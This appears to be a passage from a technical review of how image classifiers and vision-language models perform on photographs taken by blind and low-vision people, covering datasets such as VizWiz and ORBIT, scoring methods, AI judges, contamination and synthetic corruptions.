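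Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. Models trained on the photographs with this text were no more robust than models trained on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. CLIP's robustness came mainly from the greater diversity of its training images. The researchers also cite earlier work in which training on a random subset of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. By that logic, a bigger sample of the same web would improve accuracy on BLV people's photographs only as far as it improves accuracy in general.

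A 2024 study of individual concepts points the same way. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that a model needs exponentially more examples of a concept to improve on it by equal steps, and that accuracy was much lower for concepts that never appeared in training. If accuracy on a concept with *n* examples is roughly *a* + *b* log *n*, one can work out what happens when a corpus grows *k* times in the same proportions. For a common object with *n*₁ examples and a rare one with *n*₂, the gap becomes

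$$
\big(a+b\log kn_1\big)-\big(a+b\log kn_2\big)=b\log\frac{n_1}{n_2}.
$$

Because *k* cancels out, the gap stays the same as accuracy rises for both objects, until accuracy for the common object gets close to 100%. This fits Massiceti and colleagues' finding that CLIP's accuracy gap between disability objects and others stayed roughly constant as the training data grew. They also found seven times as many noun phrases in LAION-2B as in LAION-400M, but less than four times as many different ones.

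The formula also suggests that a small, well-chosen addition could help a lot. Adding 9,900 pictures to an existing 100 should help as much as adding 99 million to an existing one million. Crawling the websites of companies that make assistive devices would take much less work than enlarging the whole corpus.

There is also contrary evidence, mostly about unusual images in general. The gap between BLV people's photographs and web images was 22.8 points for a small CLIP model trained on 14 million image-text pairs, but 6.7 points for the largest model, trained on LAION-2B. The models differ in both size and training data, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Li and colleagues designed six distortions strange enough to be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, which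 suggests that large models can handle distortions that were rare in their training data. However, the task was to choose among 16 broad categories, such as bottle and boat, which is much easier than reading the label on a bottle.

Filtering has also improved accuracy in tests, even on unusual images. A model trained on Gadre and colleagues' whole pool scored 72.3% on ImageNet and 61.2% on a group of shifted versions of it. A model trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered subset about a ninth the size of the pool, scored 79.2% and 67.9%. But none of Gadre and colleagues' 38 test sets consists of photographs by blind or low-vision people, so anyone who chooses filters by these scores could lose accuracy on such photographs without noticing.

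Today's commercial models may also learn from pictures that public corpora lack, such as licensed collections and photographs that people upload from their phones. Licensed stock photographs would mostly add more of what is already common on the web. Phone uploads are more promising, because sighted people also photograph labels, error messages and broken appliances to ask a chatbot about them. These pictures resemble BLV people's photographs in purpose, though probably less in framing. Taylor and colleagues point out that developers of image generators have become cautious about disclosing their training data. When developers keep this data private, outsiders can't count the guide canes or blurred labels in it, so they have to test the finished model on BLV people's photographs.

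## Choosing test images and a way of scoring answers

A test on BLV people's photographs needs images, reference answers and a rule for comparing a model's answers with the reference answers. Each choice can change the result by many percentage points, so it is best to make all three before seeing any scores.

### The public test sets

Most public test photographs come from the VizWiz app. VizWiz-VQA keeps the users' own questions, with ten crowdworkers' answers to each. To build VizWiz-Classification, Bafghi and Gurari asked crowdworkers which of 200 ImageNet categories they could see in VizWiz photographs (*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*). This dataset suits models that can only name objects. Garg and colleagues labelled VizWiz photographs of packaged goods with the product, brand and variety.

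For *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021), blind and low-vision people filmed their belongings, both alone ("clean" videos) and among other things ("clutter" videos). In the original task, a model learns a user's objects from a few of that user's clean videos, then has to recognise them in new videos. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) reused 1,069 of the clips to test general models.

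*EgoBlind* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains everyday first-person footage that blind people posted on sites such as Bilibili and TikTok. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses longer videos and adds tasks in which a model must warn of a hazard without being asked or guide someone step by step.

| Test set | Who took the images | Task | Size | Flaw labels | What it can't show |
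|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz-VQA | VizWiz users, about 2011–2015 | Answer the user's question | 31,173 questions | Yes, from Chiu and colleagues | Today's phones and packaging; private documents |
| VizWiz-Classification | VizWiz users | Name an object | 8,900 photographs | For 7,147 photographs | Reading; objects outside ImageNet, such as guide canes |
| Product set | VizWiz users | Name product, brand and variety | 1,859 photographs | Yes | Clothing, screens, documents; products the researchers couldn't identify |
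| ORBIT | 77 BLV people filming for research | Recognise the user's own objects | 3,822 videos of 486 objects | No, but boxes mark the object in clutter videos | What people ask; small print |
| EgoBlind | Blind people who post videos | Answer a question at a given moment | 1,329 clips, 5,311 questions | No | Photographs taken to get an answer |
| VIABench | Blind people (530 videos) and trained annotators (231) | Warn, answer, guide | 761 videos, 14,526 annotations | Partly: the model must notice an unusable view | How blind people follow guidance, since annotators staged those videos |

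The first three sets draw on the same collection of photographs, so good results on all three are much weaker evidence than good results on three independent collections.

The video sets have a selection problem of their own, because the footage comes from people who chose to publish it. Most of EgoBlind's questions also began as drafts by GPT-4o, prompted to act as a blind user. Sighted and blind volunteers then removed or edited many of these drafts. Only 541 questions came from what people said in the videos, and blind volunteers added about 300 more.

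Few datasets pair recent photographs with real questions. *Say It My Way* (2026) offers 408 annotated exchanges between blind users and Be My AI, from a lab session and a diary study. These are enough to check whether a result from VizWiz still holds, but too few to split by flaw and object type.

### Which photographs to keep

Researchers often drop photographs that people can't recognise, since nobody can write a reference answer for them. Dropping them raises the score. Garg and colleagues first removed photographs that three or more of five crowdworkers had found unrecognisable. After a manual search for products, they had 729 photographs without flaws and 1,696 with flaws. They then dropped any whose product they couldn't verify, which kept all 729 flawless photographs but only 1,130 of the flawed ones.

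The best model named 846 of those 1,130 products correctly, or 75%. If the 566 dropped photographs counted as failures, the figure would be 846 out of 1,696, or 50%. Neither number is wrong. The first measures how the model compares with careful sighted people, and the second is closer to how often a user who sends a flawed photograph learns what the product is. (Even the second leaves out the photographs removed at the start.)

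VizWiz-Classification has a similar filter. A photograph could be included only if at least two of its five captions mentioned one of the chosen categories, so objects that were hard to name because of blur were less likely to appear in the dataset.

A test set that keeps every photograph needs a label for questions that can't be answered from the picture. VizWiz-VQA has two such labels, "unsuitable image" and "unanswerable". Anyone scoring abstention (a model declining to answer) should count the two as one reply, because otherwise the votes split between them. EgoBlind also keeps such questions, and about a tenth of its reference answers are "I do not know".

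The crowd's labels for which VizWiz questions can be answered are less certain than they look. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Xu and colleagues (2024) hired 20 experienced describers to answer 600 VizWiz questions. The experts answered 99 of the 230 questions that the crowd had marked unanswerable, and declined to answer 61 of the 370 that the crowd had answered, so they agreed with the crowd on 440 questions, or 73%. (The paper's text gives 52%, which doesn't fit its own figures.) A model that matches the crowd's labels more than 73% of the time isn't necessarily better than the experts at judging photographs.

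Recall and precision describe how well a model abstains. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and precision is the share of declined questions that are unanswerable. In Huh and colleagues' test, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, had a recall of 82% and a precision of 66%. It declined 47% of all questions, although the crowd marked only 38% as unanswerable. A model can reach perfect recall by declining every question, so neither measure is very informative alone.

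The test should include unanswerable questions, because without them a model that always answers can score higher than one that declines when it should. Suppose 70 of 100 questions can be answered from the photograph. On those 70, Model A always answers and gets 56 right (80%) and 14 wrong, while Model B gets 52 right (74%) and 10 wrong and declines 8. On the other 30, A invents 30 answers, while B invents 5 and declines 25. In total, A gives 44 wrong answers and B gives 15, so a person holding a box of pills would be better off with B. Reporting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately shows this difference, which a single percentage would hide.

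### Short answers

The usual score for short answers comes from *VQA* (2015), which introduced the general task of answering free-form questions about images. It compares a model's answer *a* with those of ten people:

$$
\mathrm{accuracy}(a)=\min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who answered } a}{3},\ 1\right)
$$

An answer that three people gave earns full marks, but the standard software leaves out each of the ten people who answered in turn and averages the ten scores, which lowers some results slightly. Suppose ten people see the blurred tin of chowder and the question "What is this?" Four reply "soup", three "unanswerable", two "corn chowder" and one "chicken corn chowder".

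| Model's answer | People who gave it | Simple score | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| unanswerable | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| corn chowder | 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| chicken corn chowder | 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Campbell's Chunky Chicken Corn Chowder | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives credit for matching the answers of crowd workers who were told to be brief, and two thirds of the VizWiz answers are a single word. The most useful answer can score zero because nobody typed exactly the same words. A chatbot that replies in a full sentence also scores zero under exact matching, so testers have to tell it to answer in a word or two. They are then testing behaviour that users of an app may never see.

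A model can exceed the human score just by predicting the most common answer. Gurari and colleagues calculated the human score by comparing each person's answer with the other nine, and got an average accuracy of 75%. In the example above, the ten people would average 67%, while a model that answers "soup" would get 100%. Based on the levels of agreement that Gurari and colleagues report, a model that always gave the most common answer would score about 93% on VizWiz-VQA. A score of 80% would be well below that ceiling, and it would not prove that the model sees better than people do.

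### Captions and product names

Captions are longer, so the older measures count shared words instead of looking for an exact match. A simple version of BLEU, a measure from machine translation, combines the share of the caption's single words that appear in the reference (*p*₁) with the share of its word pairs that do (*p*₂):

$$
\mathrm{BLEU}_2=B\sqrt{p_1p_2},\qquad B=\min\left(1,\ e^{\,1-r/c}\right)
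$$

Here *c* is the length of the caption and *r* that of the reference, so *B* penalises short captions. For example, if the reference is "a can of Campbell's chunky chicken corn chowder", the caption "a can of Campbell's chunky chicken noodle soup" names the wrong soup but scores 0.73, because six of its eight words and five of its seven pairs match the reference. The caption "chicken corn chowder from Campbell's" names the right soup, but four of its five words and two of its four pairs match, and with the penalty for length it scores 0.35.

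CIDEr, a measure made for image captions, gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the dataset. This helps because "chowder" counts for more than "a can of". But "Campbell's" is also rare, so a caption can score enough for the brand to offset naming the wrong variety. The references are another problem, because Garg and colleagues found that the crowdworkers' captions varied in whether they identified the product correctly and in how much detail they gave. If the references say only "a can of soup", neither measure can penalise the wrong variety.

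CLIPScore needs no reference captions because it is based on CLIP's measure of similarity between the photograph and the caption. It therefore has CLIP's weaknesses. It may be less accurate on blurred photographs, and captions naming two different soups of the same brand may get almost the same score. Garg and colleagues warn that a flawed photograph can affect such scores, so a low CLIPScore could result from a bad caption or just a bad picture.

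Measures such as CLIPScore also don't account for context. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, asked BLV participants to rate descriptions and found that they valued information that depended on where an image appeared. For a photographed tin, the closest equivalent is the user's question. *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025) used BLV participants' preferences to build training data for a new automatic measure. This approach is sensible, but answers still need a separate check for factual accuracy.

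### Long answers and AI judges

Current assistants tend to answer in several sentences. Huh and colleagues built VizWiz-LF to study such answers. It contains about 4,200 long answers to the 600 questions, from the expert describers and six models. The experts' answers averaged 41 words, compared with 1.7 for the original crowd answers.

The researchers sorted each sentence by its role, such as answering, explaining, suggesting a better photograph or admitting failure, and then scored a sample of 360 answers. On ROUGE, another measure of shared words, Google's Gemini scored 0.19 against the short crowd answers, while the human experts scored 0.06 and GPT-4V 0.04. Gemini scored higher largely because its answers were brief. When they scored only the sentences that answered the question, the three scores were almost equal, at 0.22, 0.20 and 0.19.

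A language model can also act as the judge, deciding whether an answer agrees with the reference. This was the only automatic method in Huh and colleagues' study that correlated even moderately with human ratings, and it ranked GPT-4V and the experts ahead of Gemini. But AI judges can be too lenient. Garg and colleagues cite evidence that they may accept slightly wrong product descriptions, such as Diet Coke for Coke Zero. *PAVE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites EgoBlind's reference answers to suit BLV users. In that study, some models got credit for long answers that guessed at both a button and a handle, which would be little help to someone standing in front of the door. The study also scores usefulness separately from correctness, which at least exposes the problem.

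Leniency also makes differences look smaller. If a judge passes a share *e* of wrong answers and every right one, a true accuracy of *A* appears as

$$
A_{\text{observed}}=A+e(1-A).
$$

If the judge marks 20% of wrong answers as correct (*e* = 20%), a model that is right on 95% of sharp photographs and 75% of flawed ones will score 96% and 80%, so the measured accuracy gap is 16 points instead of 20. The gap shrinks further if the judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers on blurred photographs than on sharp ones.

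Garg and colleagues avoided this by checking all 7,436 captions by hand. The checkers could not see the models' names or the flaw labels. They first practised on the same 200 captions and agreed closely (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.859, where 1 is perfect agreement). A less laborious compromise is to check a few hundred answers by hand, measure how often the AI judge marks wrong answers as correct in each group of photographs, and correct the totals.

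The choice of human judges also matters. In Huh and colleagues' study, 20 BLV and 20 sighted people rated answers. BLV raters found all three kinds of long answer plausible, with an average of 0.84 out of 1, but sighted raters who saw the photographs rated Gemini's as significantly less correct. Sighted raters who didn't see the photographs couldn't replace BLV raters either. It makes sense for people who can see the photograph to judge whether an answer is true, and for BLV people to judge whether it is relevant and useful. The BLV raters, for example, found GPT-4V's frequent remarks about blurry photographs repetitive unless the remarks explained why it couldn't answer.

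### Small groups

Results should come separately for each flaw and type of object, but the groups soon become small. In the product set, only 12 photographs had obstruction or bad lighting as their single flaw. GPT-4.1 identified 11 of them, or 91.7%, which looks better than its result for blur. For *k* correct answers out of *n*, with *p̂* = *k*/*n*, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy:

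$$
\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}
$$

At 95% confidence (*z* = 1.96), 11 correct answers out of 12 give a range of 65% to 99%. For the 143 photographs whose only flaw was blur, 112 correct answers give a range of 71% to 84%. The first range contains the second, so we can't tell from these data which flaw is worse for the model.

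The formula assumes that the photographs are independent, but several pictures of one person's kitchen are related, and neighbouring frames of a video are even more so. ORBIT has 2.7 million frames but only 17 people in its test group, so a fair interval would come from resampling the people instead of the frames. This isn't possible with VizWiz, because its makers removed clues to who had asked each question, so its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

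The number of photographs per object category is just as uneven, ranging from 4 to 1,311 in VizWiz-Classification, so the average over all photographs mostly reflects the common categories. Averaging the categories' accuracies gives rare objects equal weight, but the accuracy of a category with four photographs changes by 25 percentage points whenever one answer changes. Both averages are worth reporting. Bafghi and Gurari count a prediction as correct if it matches any of a photograph's labels, which is fair when a photograph shows both a lamp and its lampshade and the model names only the lampshade.

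The flaw groups may also overlap. VizWiz-Classification has 3,949 "clean" photographs and 5,193 "corrupted" ones, but only 7,147 photographs have flaw labels. At least 1,995 must therefore be in both groups, which the two-vote rule allows. Because of this overlap, a comparison between the groups will tend to understate the effect of flaws. The product set will tend to overstate it, because it includes only photographs on which at least four workers agreed and leaves out the doubtful cases in between.

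### Photographs the model has already seen

VizWiz has been public since 2018, so its photographs and answers may be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. LMMs-Lab's *Large-scale Multi-modality Models Evaluation Suite* includes a copy of VizWiz-VQA formatted for one-click testing, which is convenient but puts the data in one more place. The makers of VizWiz withhold the answers to the official test questions but publish those to the training and validation questions, and researchers often use these public parts. Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026), for instance, tested Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL on the 4,319 validation questions in *HalluPrism*. Garg and colleagues took their product photographs from the training part. Their labels are new, but a model may have learned from the photographs and the old captions.

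Contamination inflates a score, as a lenient judge does. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test and gets 60% of the rest right, it scores 68%. It can also recall memorised answers when the photographs are blurred, which makes it look more robust than it is.

Legitimate training on VizWiz can also make scores misleading, though less obviously. When Gurari and colleagues fine-tuned one early model on the 20,000 training questions, its accuracy rose from 14% to 47%. Accuracy rose from 7% to 78% on unanswerable questions, but only from 14% to 28% on the largest group of answerable ones. Weighted by how common each type is, about three quarters of the improvement came from learning when to say "unanswerable", which is useful but is a different skill from recognizing what is in a photograph.

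A high published score on VizWiz may come from general ability or from training on VizWiz. Xiao and colleagues included three older models, Video-LLaVA, LLaMA-VID and VILA1.5, in their EgoBlind tests because these models had leading results on VizWiz. Finding out where such results come from requires checking the list of training data in each model's technical report. If a developer doesn't publish the list, a VizWiz score isn't enough to tell how well the model would do on unfamiliar photographs.

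Prakash and colleagues recommend replacing the photograph with a blank image and checking whether the model gives the same answer. This takes little effort and finds answers that come from the question alone. In the *PAVE* tests, fine-tuned models still got 27% to 31% of the questions right without the video, so a score of 55% is less impressive than it sounds. The blank-image test won't detect a memorised photograph, because the model needs the photograph as input to reproduce the answer.

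A better way to check for contamination is to test the model on new photographs that have never been online, taken by blind and low-vision people and labelled by the same rules as VizWiz. If the model does much worse on these than on VizWiz photographs with similar flaws and objects, contamination is a likely reason. A few hundred photographs would be enough to detect a large drop, and testers can reuse them for later models if they don't publish them.

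## Do artificial corruptions predict accuracy on real photographs?

Collecting and labelling even a few hundred photographs from BLV people takes time. It is quicker to test robustness by damaging clean, labelled images with software. The best-known test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, including several kinds of blur, extra brightness, noise and fog, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at five strengths each. Any loss of accuracy must come from the damage, because nothing else about the image has changed.

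ImageNet-C could substitute for real photographs if it predicted a model's accuracy on them, or at least which of two models would be more accurate. Bafghi and Gurari checked this in 2023 with VizWiz-Classification. The models they tested are now old, but the comparison is unusually direct.

### The photographs and the models

Bafghi and Gurari used captions to narrow about 39,000 VizWiz photographs to 15,567 that probably showed an ImageNet category. Three crowdworkers then labelled each one, and at least two had to agree on a label for it to count, which left 8,900 photographs. About 36% of these have more than one label, and any of them counts as correct. ImageNet has only one correct label per image, so the VizWiz test is easier in this respect.

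The researchers tested 100 image classifiers in three groups. Thirty were standard models trained on ImageNet. Sixty had extra training to make them more robust, such as training on altered images or on images with tiny changes designed to fool a model (adversarial training). The other ten were trained on much larger collections, such as a billion Instagram pictures.

### How effective robustness works

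A model that is more accurate overall will also score higher on difficult images, so that score alone doesn't show whether the model is robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Model A, which scores 80% on standard images and 75% on shifted ones, and Model B, which scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with only 5 for A.

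Effective robustness, the measure that Fang and colleagues used for CLIP, separates the two effects. Researchers plot the shifted accuracy of many ordinary models against their standard accuracy and fit a line, which gives the expected shifted accuracy for each standard accuracy. A model's effective robustness is how far its shifted accuracy is above or below that line. If the line predicts 70% for Model A and 78% for Model B, and they score 75% and 76%, their effective robustness is 5 points and −2 points.

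A person using an app would still be slightly better off with B. Effective robustness can even rise while accuracy falls. In one of Taori and colleagues' tests, which used video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But those that used ResNet-50, a common design, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than a ResNet-50 without that training. Accuracy on the shifted images is therefore worth reporting as well.

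### Most of the gap remains on clean photographs

On average, the 100 models were about 36 percentage points less accurate on the VizWiz photographs than on ImageNet. The best one, VOLO, scored 87.0% on ImageNet and 57.2% on VizWiz. The average gap was 32 points for photographs labelled clean and 42 for flawed ones. About three quarters of the gap on flawed photographs is therefore present without the flaws, and a test that only adds corruptions to ImageNet images cannot measure that part of the gap.

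About half of the "clean" photographs also have a flaw label. Even if these were as hard for the models as the average flawed photograph, the gap on the other half would still be about 21 points.

The cause of the gap on clean photographs is less clear. Bafghi and Gurari found that VizWiz pictures of the same kind of object vary more than ImageNet's do, which probably contributes. Rare categories don't seem to be the main reason, because models were about as accurate on them as on the whole dataset. Models trained on ImageNet may also have an advantage on its test images, which came from the same sources as their training images. For CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet, Massiceti and colleagues found a gap of only 15 points between BLV users' images and web images, although they used different web images for comparison.

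Bafghi and Gurari also compared each flaw with the clean photographs:

| Label | Photographs | Average gap from clean photographs | VOLO's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3,949 | – | 59.7% |
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 points | 55.4% |
| Blur | 2,528 | 6.0 points | 56.9% |
| Framing | 3,755 | 7.5 points | 54.7% |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 points | 53.1% |
| Rotation | 1,112 | 14.6 points | 49.6% |
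| Obstruction | 169 | 17.5 points | 40.8% |

They report an overall gap of 10.3 points between clean and flawed photographs. This is the unweighted average of the six gaps in the table, so the 169 obstructed photographs count as much as the 3,755 badly framed ones. Weighting each flaw by its number of photographs gives about 8 points.

The results for darkness, brightness and obstruction are uncertain because there are so few photographs of each kind. The 95% interval for VOLO's accuracy on dark photographs is 50% to 61%, which includes its accuracy on clean ones. On obstructed photographs the interval is 34% to 48%, so obstruction clearly lowers its accuracy.

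The flaws affected people and models differently. Crowdworkers could recognise most rotated photographs, but rotation lowered the models' accuracy more than blur did. Over 40% of dark photographs were unrecognisable to people, yet darkness lowered the models' accuracy by only about 5 points. The caption filter probably explains much of this, since it would have excluded most photographs too dark to recognise.

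### Comparing ImageNet-C with real flaws

None of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions reproduces framing, rotation or obstruction flaws. Framing is the most common flaw in the table, and the other two have the largest gaps. Software can easily crop an image, rotate it or cover part of it, so developers could add these tests themselves. ImageNet-C does include snow, frost and fog, which matter less for indoor photographs.

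For the flaws that have a counterpart in ImageNet-C, Bafghi and Gurari plotted the accuracy of 90 models on the artificial corruptions against their accuracy on real photographs. The fitted line had a slope of 0.69 for brightness, 0.42 for blur and 0.56 for all corruptions together. The slope for blur means that a model that scores 10 points higher than another on artificial blur tends to score only 4.2 points higher on real blur.

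The slope doesn't show how closely the models follow the line. Even with a slope of 0.42, ImageNet-C would rank the models correctly if they all lay exactly on the line. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites evidence that robustness to artificial blur strongly predicts robustness to real blur. The two findings can both be true, because the slope reflects the size of the differences between models, while prediction depends on how reliably those differences go in the same direction.

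The average gap between artificial and real images was 32 points for brightness, but only 12 for blur and 9.5 for all corruptions. The smaller gap for blur doesn't prove that artificial blur is realistic, because ImageNet-C's scores depend on how strong its makers set each corruption. A stronger blur would lower the scores and narrow the gap without making the images more like real photographs. Real overexposure can also look different from an evenly brightened image, as when a phone's flash leaves a bright spot in a dark room.

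The gap was also wider for better models. Across all corruptions combined, the weakest models were about equally accurate on artificial and real images, while others did up to 24 points worse on the real ones. ImageNet-C was therefore most misleading for the models developers would be most likely to choose.

### Did robustness training help?

Bafghi and Gurari calculated the average effective robustness of each group, in percentage points:

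| Accuracy predicted from → to | Standard | Trained for robustness | Trained on more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → all VizWiz photographs | −1.3 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Clean → flawed VizWiz photographs | −0.3 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet-C → flawed VizWiz photographs | 0.1 | −0.2 | 4.6 |

Robustness training, including training on artificial corruptions, brought no meaningful benefit. The second row is the most direct test of whether it helps with flaws, and there the robust models beat the standard ones by only about 0.3 points. In the first row they lead by 1.4 points, which is little compared with a gap of 36. (Zero in this table isn't the level of a standard model. Weighted by group size, the averages in the first row come to about zero, which suggests that the researchers fitted the line to all 100 models. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to standard models only.)

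Bafghi and Gurari suspect that the robust models are over-optimised for ImageNet-C. If so, they should do clearly worse on real photographs than standard models with the same ImageNet-C score. They did only 0.3 points worse, which is weak evidence for over-optimisation.

More training data helped more, by 5.0 points over standard models in the first row, but this advantage almost disappears in the second. Models trained on more data recognised more objects in BLV people's photographs, but flaws still lowered their accuracy about as much as expected. All 100 models were classifiers for ImageNet's categories, so the results don't settle whether artificially degraded pictures are useful for adapting a VLM.

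### Evidence from other kinds of images

Taori and colleagues had found much the same with 204 models and photographs unrelated to blindness. Effective robustness on artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the newly collected version of ImageNet's test set. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted real shifts better than others, but none did so consistently.

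Evidence from driving is more favourable. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. Average accuracy under 15 artificial corruptions correlated at 0.76 with accuracy on real pictures taken at night or in bad weather. The correlation between artificial and real conditions was high for snow (0.87) but low for fog (0.35). Artificial frost (0.68) predicted accuracy in real fog better than artificial fog did.

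These correlations use plain accuracy, so they partly reflect that models that are accurate on one set of images tend to be accurate on others. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 classifiers on ImageNet pictures rephotographed from a screen or a print. To account for this tendency, they first predicted accuracy on the rephotographed pictures from the models' results on clean images alone. Under mild conditions, these predictions were off by an average of 4.9 points for screens and 6.6 for prints. Adding the models' results on artificially corrupted images, including their confidence, reduced the errors to 2.7 and 3.0 points.

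This is good evidence that artificial corruptions can predict the effects of a camera and its surroundings. But rephotographing an image keeps the same object, viewpoint and composition, whereas BLV people's photographs differ from web images in all three. Wei and colleagues also used the results on artificial corruptions to predict which individual images a model would get wrong. These predictions were fairly accurate under mild conditions, but barely better than chance for the most difficult prints.

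ImageNet-C has also become less useful for comparing recent models, because scores on it are approaching their ceiling, as Li and colleagues note.

### Later results on the same photographs

Accuracy on VizWiz-Classification has risen since 2023. *Propose, Match, then Vote* (Zuo, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combined VOLO with newer models. VOLO lists its 20 most likely categories. LLaVA, a vision-language model, chooses one of them based on the photograph, and Kimi, a language model, chooses one based on another vision-language model's description. If the two choices differ, several classifiers vote.

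This raised accuracy from VOLO's 57.1% to 66.6%, and an additional classifier brought it to 67.7%. Without that classifier, the system scored 68.8% on clean photographs and 61.2% on flawed ones. The newer models scored more than 9 points higher than VOLO on both, so the gap between clean and flawed photographs narrowed only from 8.0 to 7.6 points. Accuracy on obstructed photographs rose by about 12 points, but there are only 169 of them.

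Another approach is test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to new images without their labels. Gwon, Jo and colleagues (*Refining Pseudo Labels for Robust Test Time Adaptation*, 2024) point out that such methods bring large gains on ImageNet-C, where the type of damage stays the same throughout a test. On VizWiz-Classification, where the photographs have a mixture of flaws, five existing methods scored between 44.8% and 53.4%, compared with 53.2% for the same model without adaptation. Two methods raised the score by 0.2 points or less, and the other three lowered it.

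Gwon and colleagues' own method reached 60.5%. One copy of the model guesses labels for the photographs, and a second copy learns from the guesses by training only a small added layer. The method discards any guess that changes from one pass through the photographs to the next. They developed it for a competition on this dataset, so the gain may be smaller on other datasets. It also needs several passes through a collection of photographs, so an app could use it on pictures it had already received but not on a single photograph from a new user.

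## Separating the causes: picture quality, objects and words in CLIP

Bafghi and Gurari found that most of the accuracy gap remained on clean photographs, but they could not say why. Massiceti and colleagues looked for the causes in CLIP by separately testing the effects of the objects, the picture quality and the words for the objects. Newer models have overtaken the 25 versions of CLIP they tested, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the method still works for any model that can choose between labels.

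### The same task for every dataset

Accuracy on two datasets is hard to compare if a model has to choose among 80 labels in one and 20,000 in the other, so Massiceti and colleagues set the same task for every dataset. They drew 20 object classes at random and 100 pictures of each, and CLIP had to match every picture to one of the 20 names, so random guessing would score 5%. They repeated this with new classes until they had 80,000 to 100,000 pictures per dataset.

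The BLV users' images came from ORBIT and VizWiz-Classification, and the web images came from MS-COCO and Open Images. The average gap of 15 points mentioned earlier comes from this comparison. The gap ranged from 6.7 to 22.8 points, depending on the CLIP version.

A small gap is a good sign only if accuracy is high. Some of the 25 versions were trained on fewer than 15 million image-text pairs, one on just 1.4 million. A model that gets 10% of web images right can't do 15 percentage points worse on other images. This is probably why the versions with the least training data had middling gaps rather than the largest.

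### Objects

ORBIT contains 55 disability objects and 431 others. The researchers classed 42 of the 55 as objects that only BLV people use, though these include hearing aids, dictaphones and dog waste, which are not exclusive to BLV people.

Each disability object had pairs of tasks. One task in each pair used pictures of the disability object, and the other used pictures of an ordinary object. The 19 wrong options were always ordinary objects, so CLIP never had to tell a Braille display from a Braille notetaker.

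| Objects | Clean scenes | Cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objects | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| All disability objects | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Disability objects classed as exclusive to BLV people | 36.5% | 22.6% |

The accuracy gap between ordinary and disability objects was 17.1 points in clean scenes and 25.1 in cluttered ones. (The paper's text gives 21.1 points for clean scenes, but that is the average of the two.) Clutter lowered accuracy by 8 points for ordinary objects and by 16 for disability objects. One possible reason is that CLIP labels another object in the picture instead. For example, if it doesn't recognise a liquid level indicator next to a mug, it may choose "mug" when that is among the options.

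The paper's margin of error for these figures, 0.1 points, is calculated as if nearly 700,000 predictions were independent, but they cover only 55 disability objects. If accuracy varied between objects with a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin for disability objects would be about 8 points. The gap would still be clear, but its exact size would be uncertain.

Larger training sets raised accuracy on both kinds of object but did not close the gap between them. In clean scenes, the gap was 15.7 points for versions trained on fewer than 100 million pairs, 20.7 for those trained on 100 million to a billion, and 14.5 for those trained on more than a billion. In cluttered scenes, the corresponding gaps were 20.3, 28.4 and 26.2 points.

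A gap like this could come from the pictures or from the names. CLIP had to match each picture to the label that the object's owner had typed, such as "my braille displat" or "victor reader stream". Spelling doesn't seem to be the main problem, since "my braille displat" was among the five disability objects that CLIP recognised best. The five it recognised worst included the Victor Reader Stream, a talking-book player whose purpose is hard to guess from its name.

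The researchers also replaced the bare labels with descriptions of the objects written by GPT-4. With the better of two methods, accuracy on disability objects in clean scenes rose from 41.8% to 50.1%, and the gap shrank to 6.9 points. The pictures were the same, so more than half of the gap in clean scenes depended on the text. In cluttered scenes the gap was still 15.2 points. Using five example pictures of each object instead of text nearly closed the gap in clean scenes, but not in cluttered ones.

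If a model misses certain objects, the same check can be run by replacing each object's name with a plain description, such as "a device that clips onto a cup and beeps when it is nearly full". If the description helps, the model may recognize the object well enough but fail to link it to its name.

### Picture quality

Because many photographs have several flaws, Massiceti and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each flaw with the others held constant. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that CLIP names the object in picture *i* correctly. Let *x*ᵢₖ be 1 if the picture has flaw *k* and 0 if not, and let *d*ᵢ be 1 if it shows an object classed as exclusive to BLV people. The model is

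$$
\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=a+\sum_k b_k x_{ik}+c\,d_i+\sum_k g_k\,d_i x_{ik}.
$$

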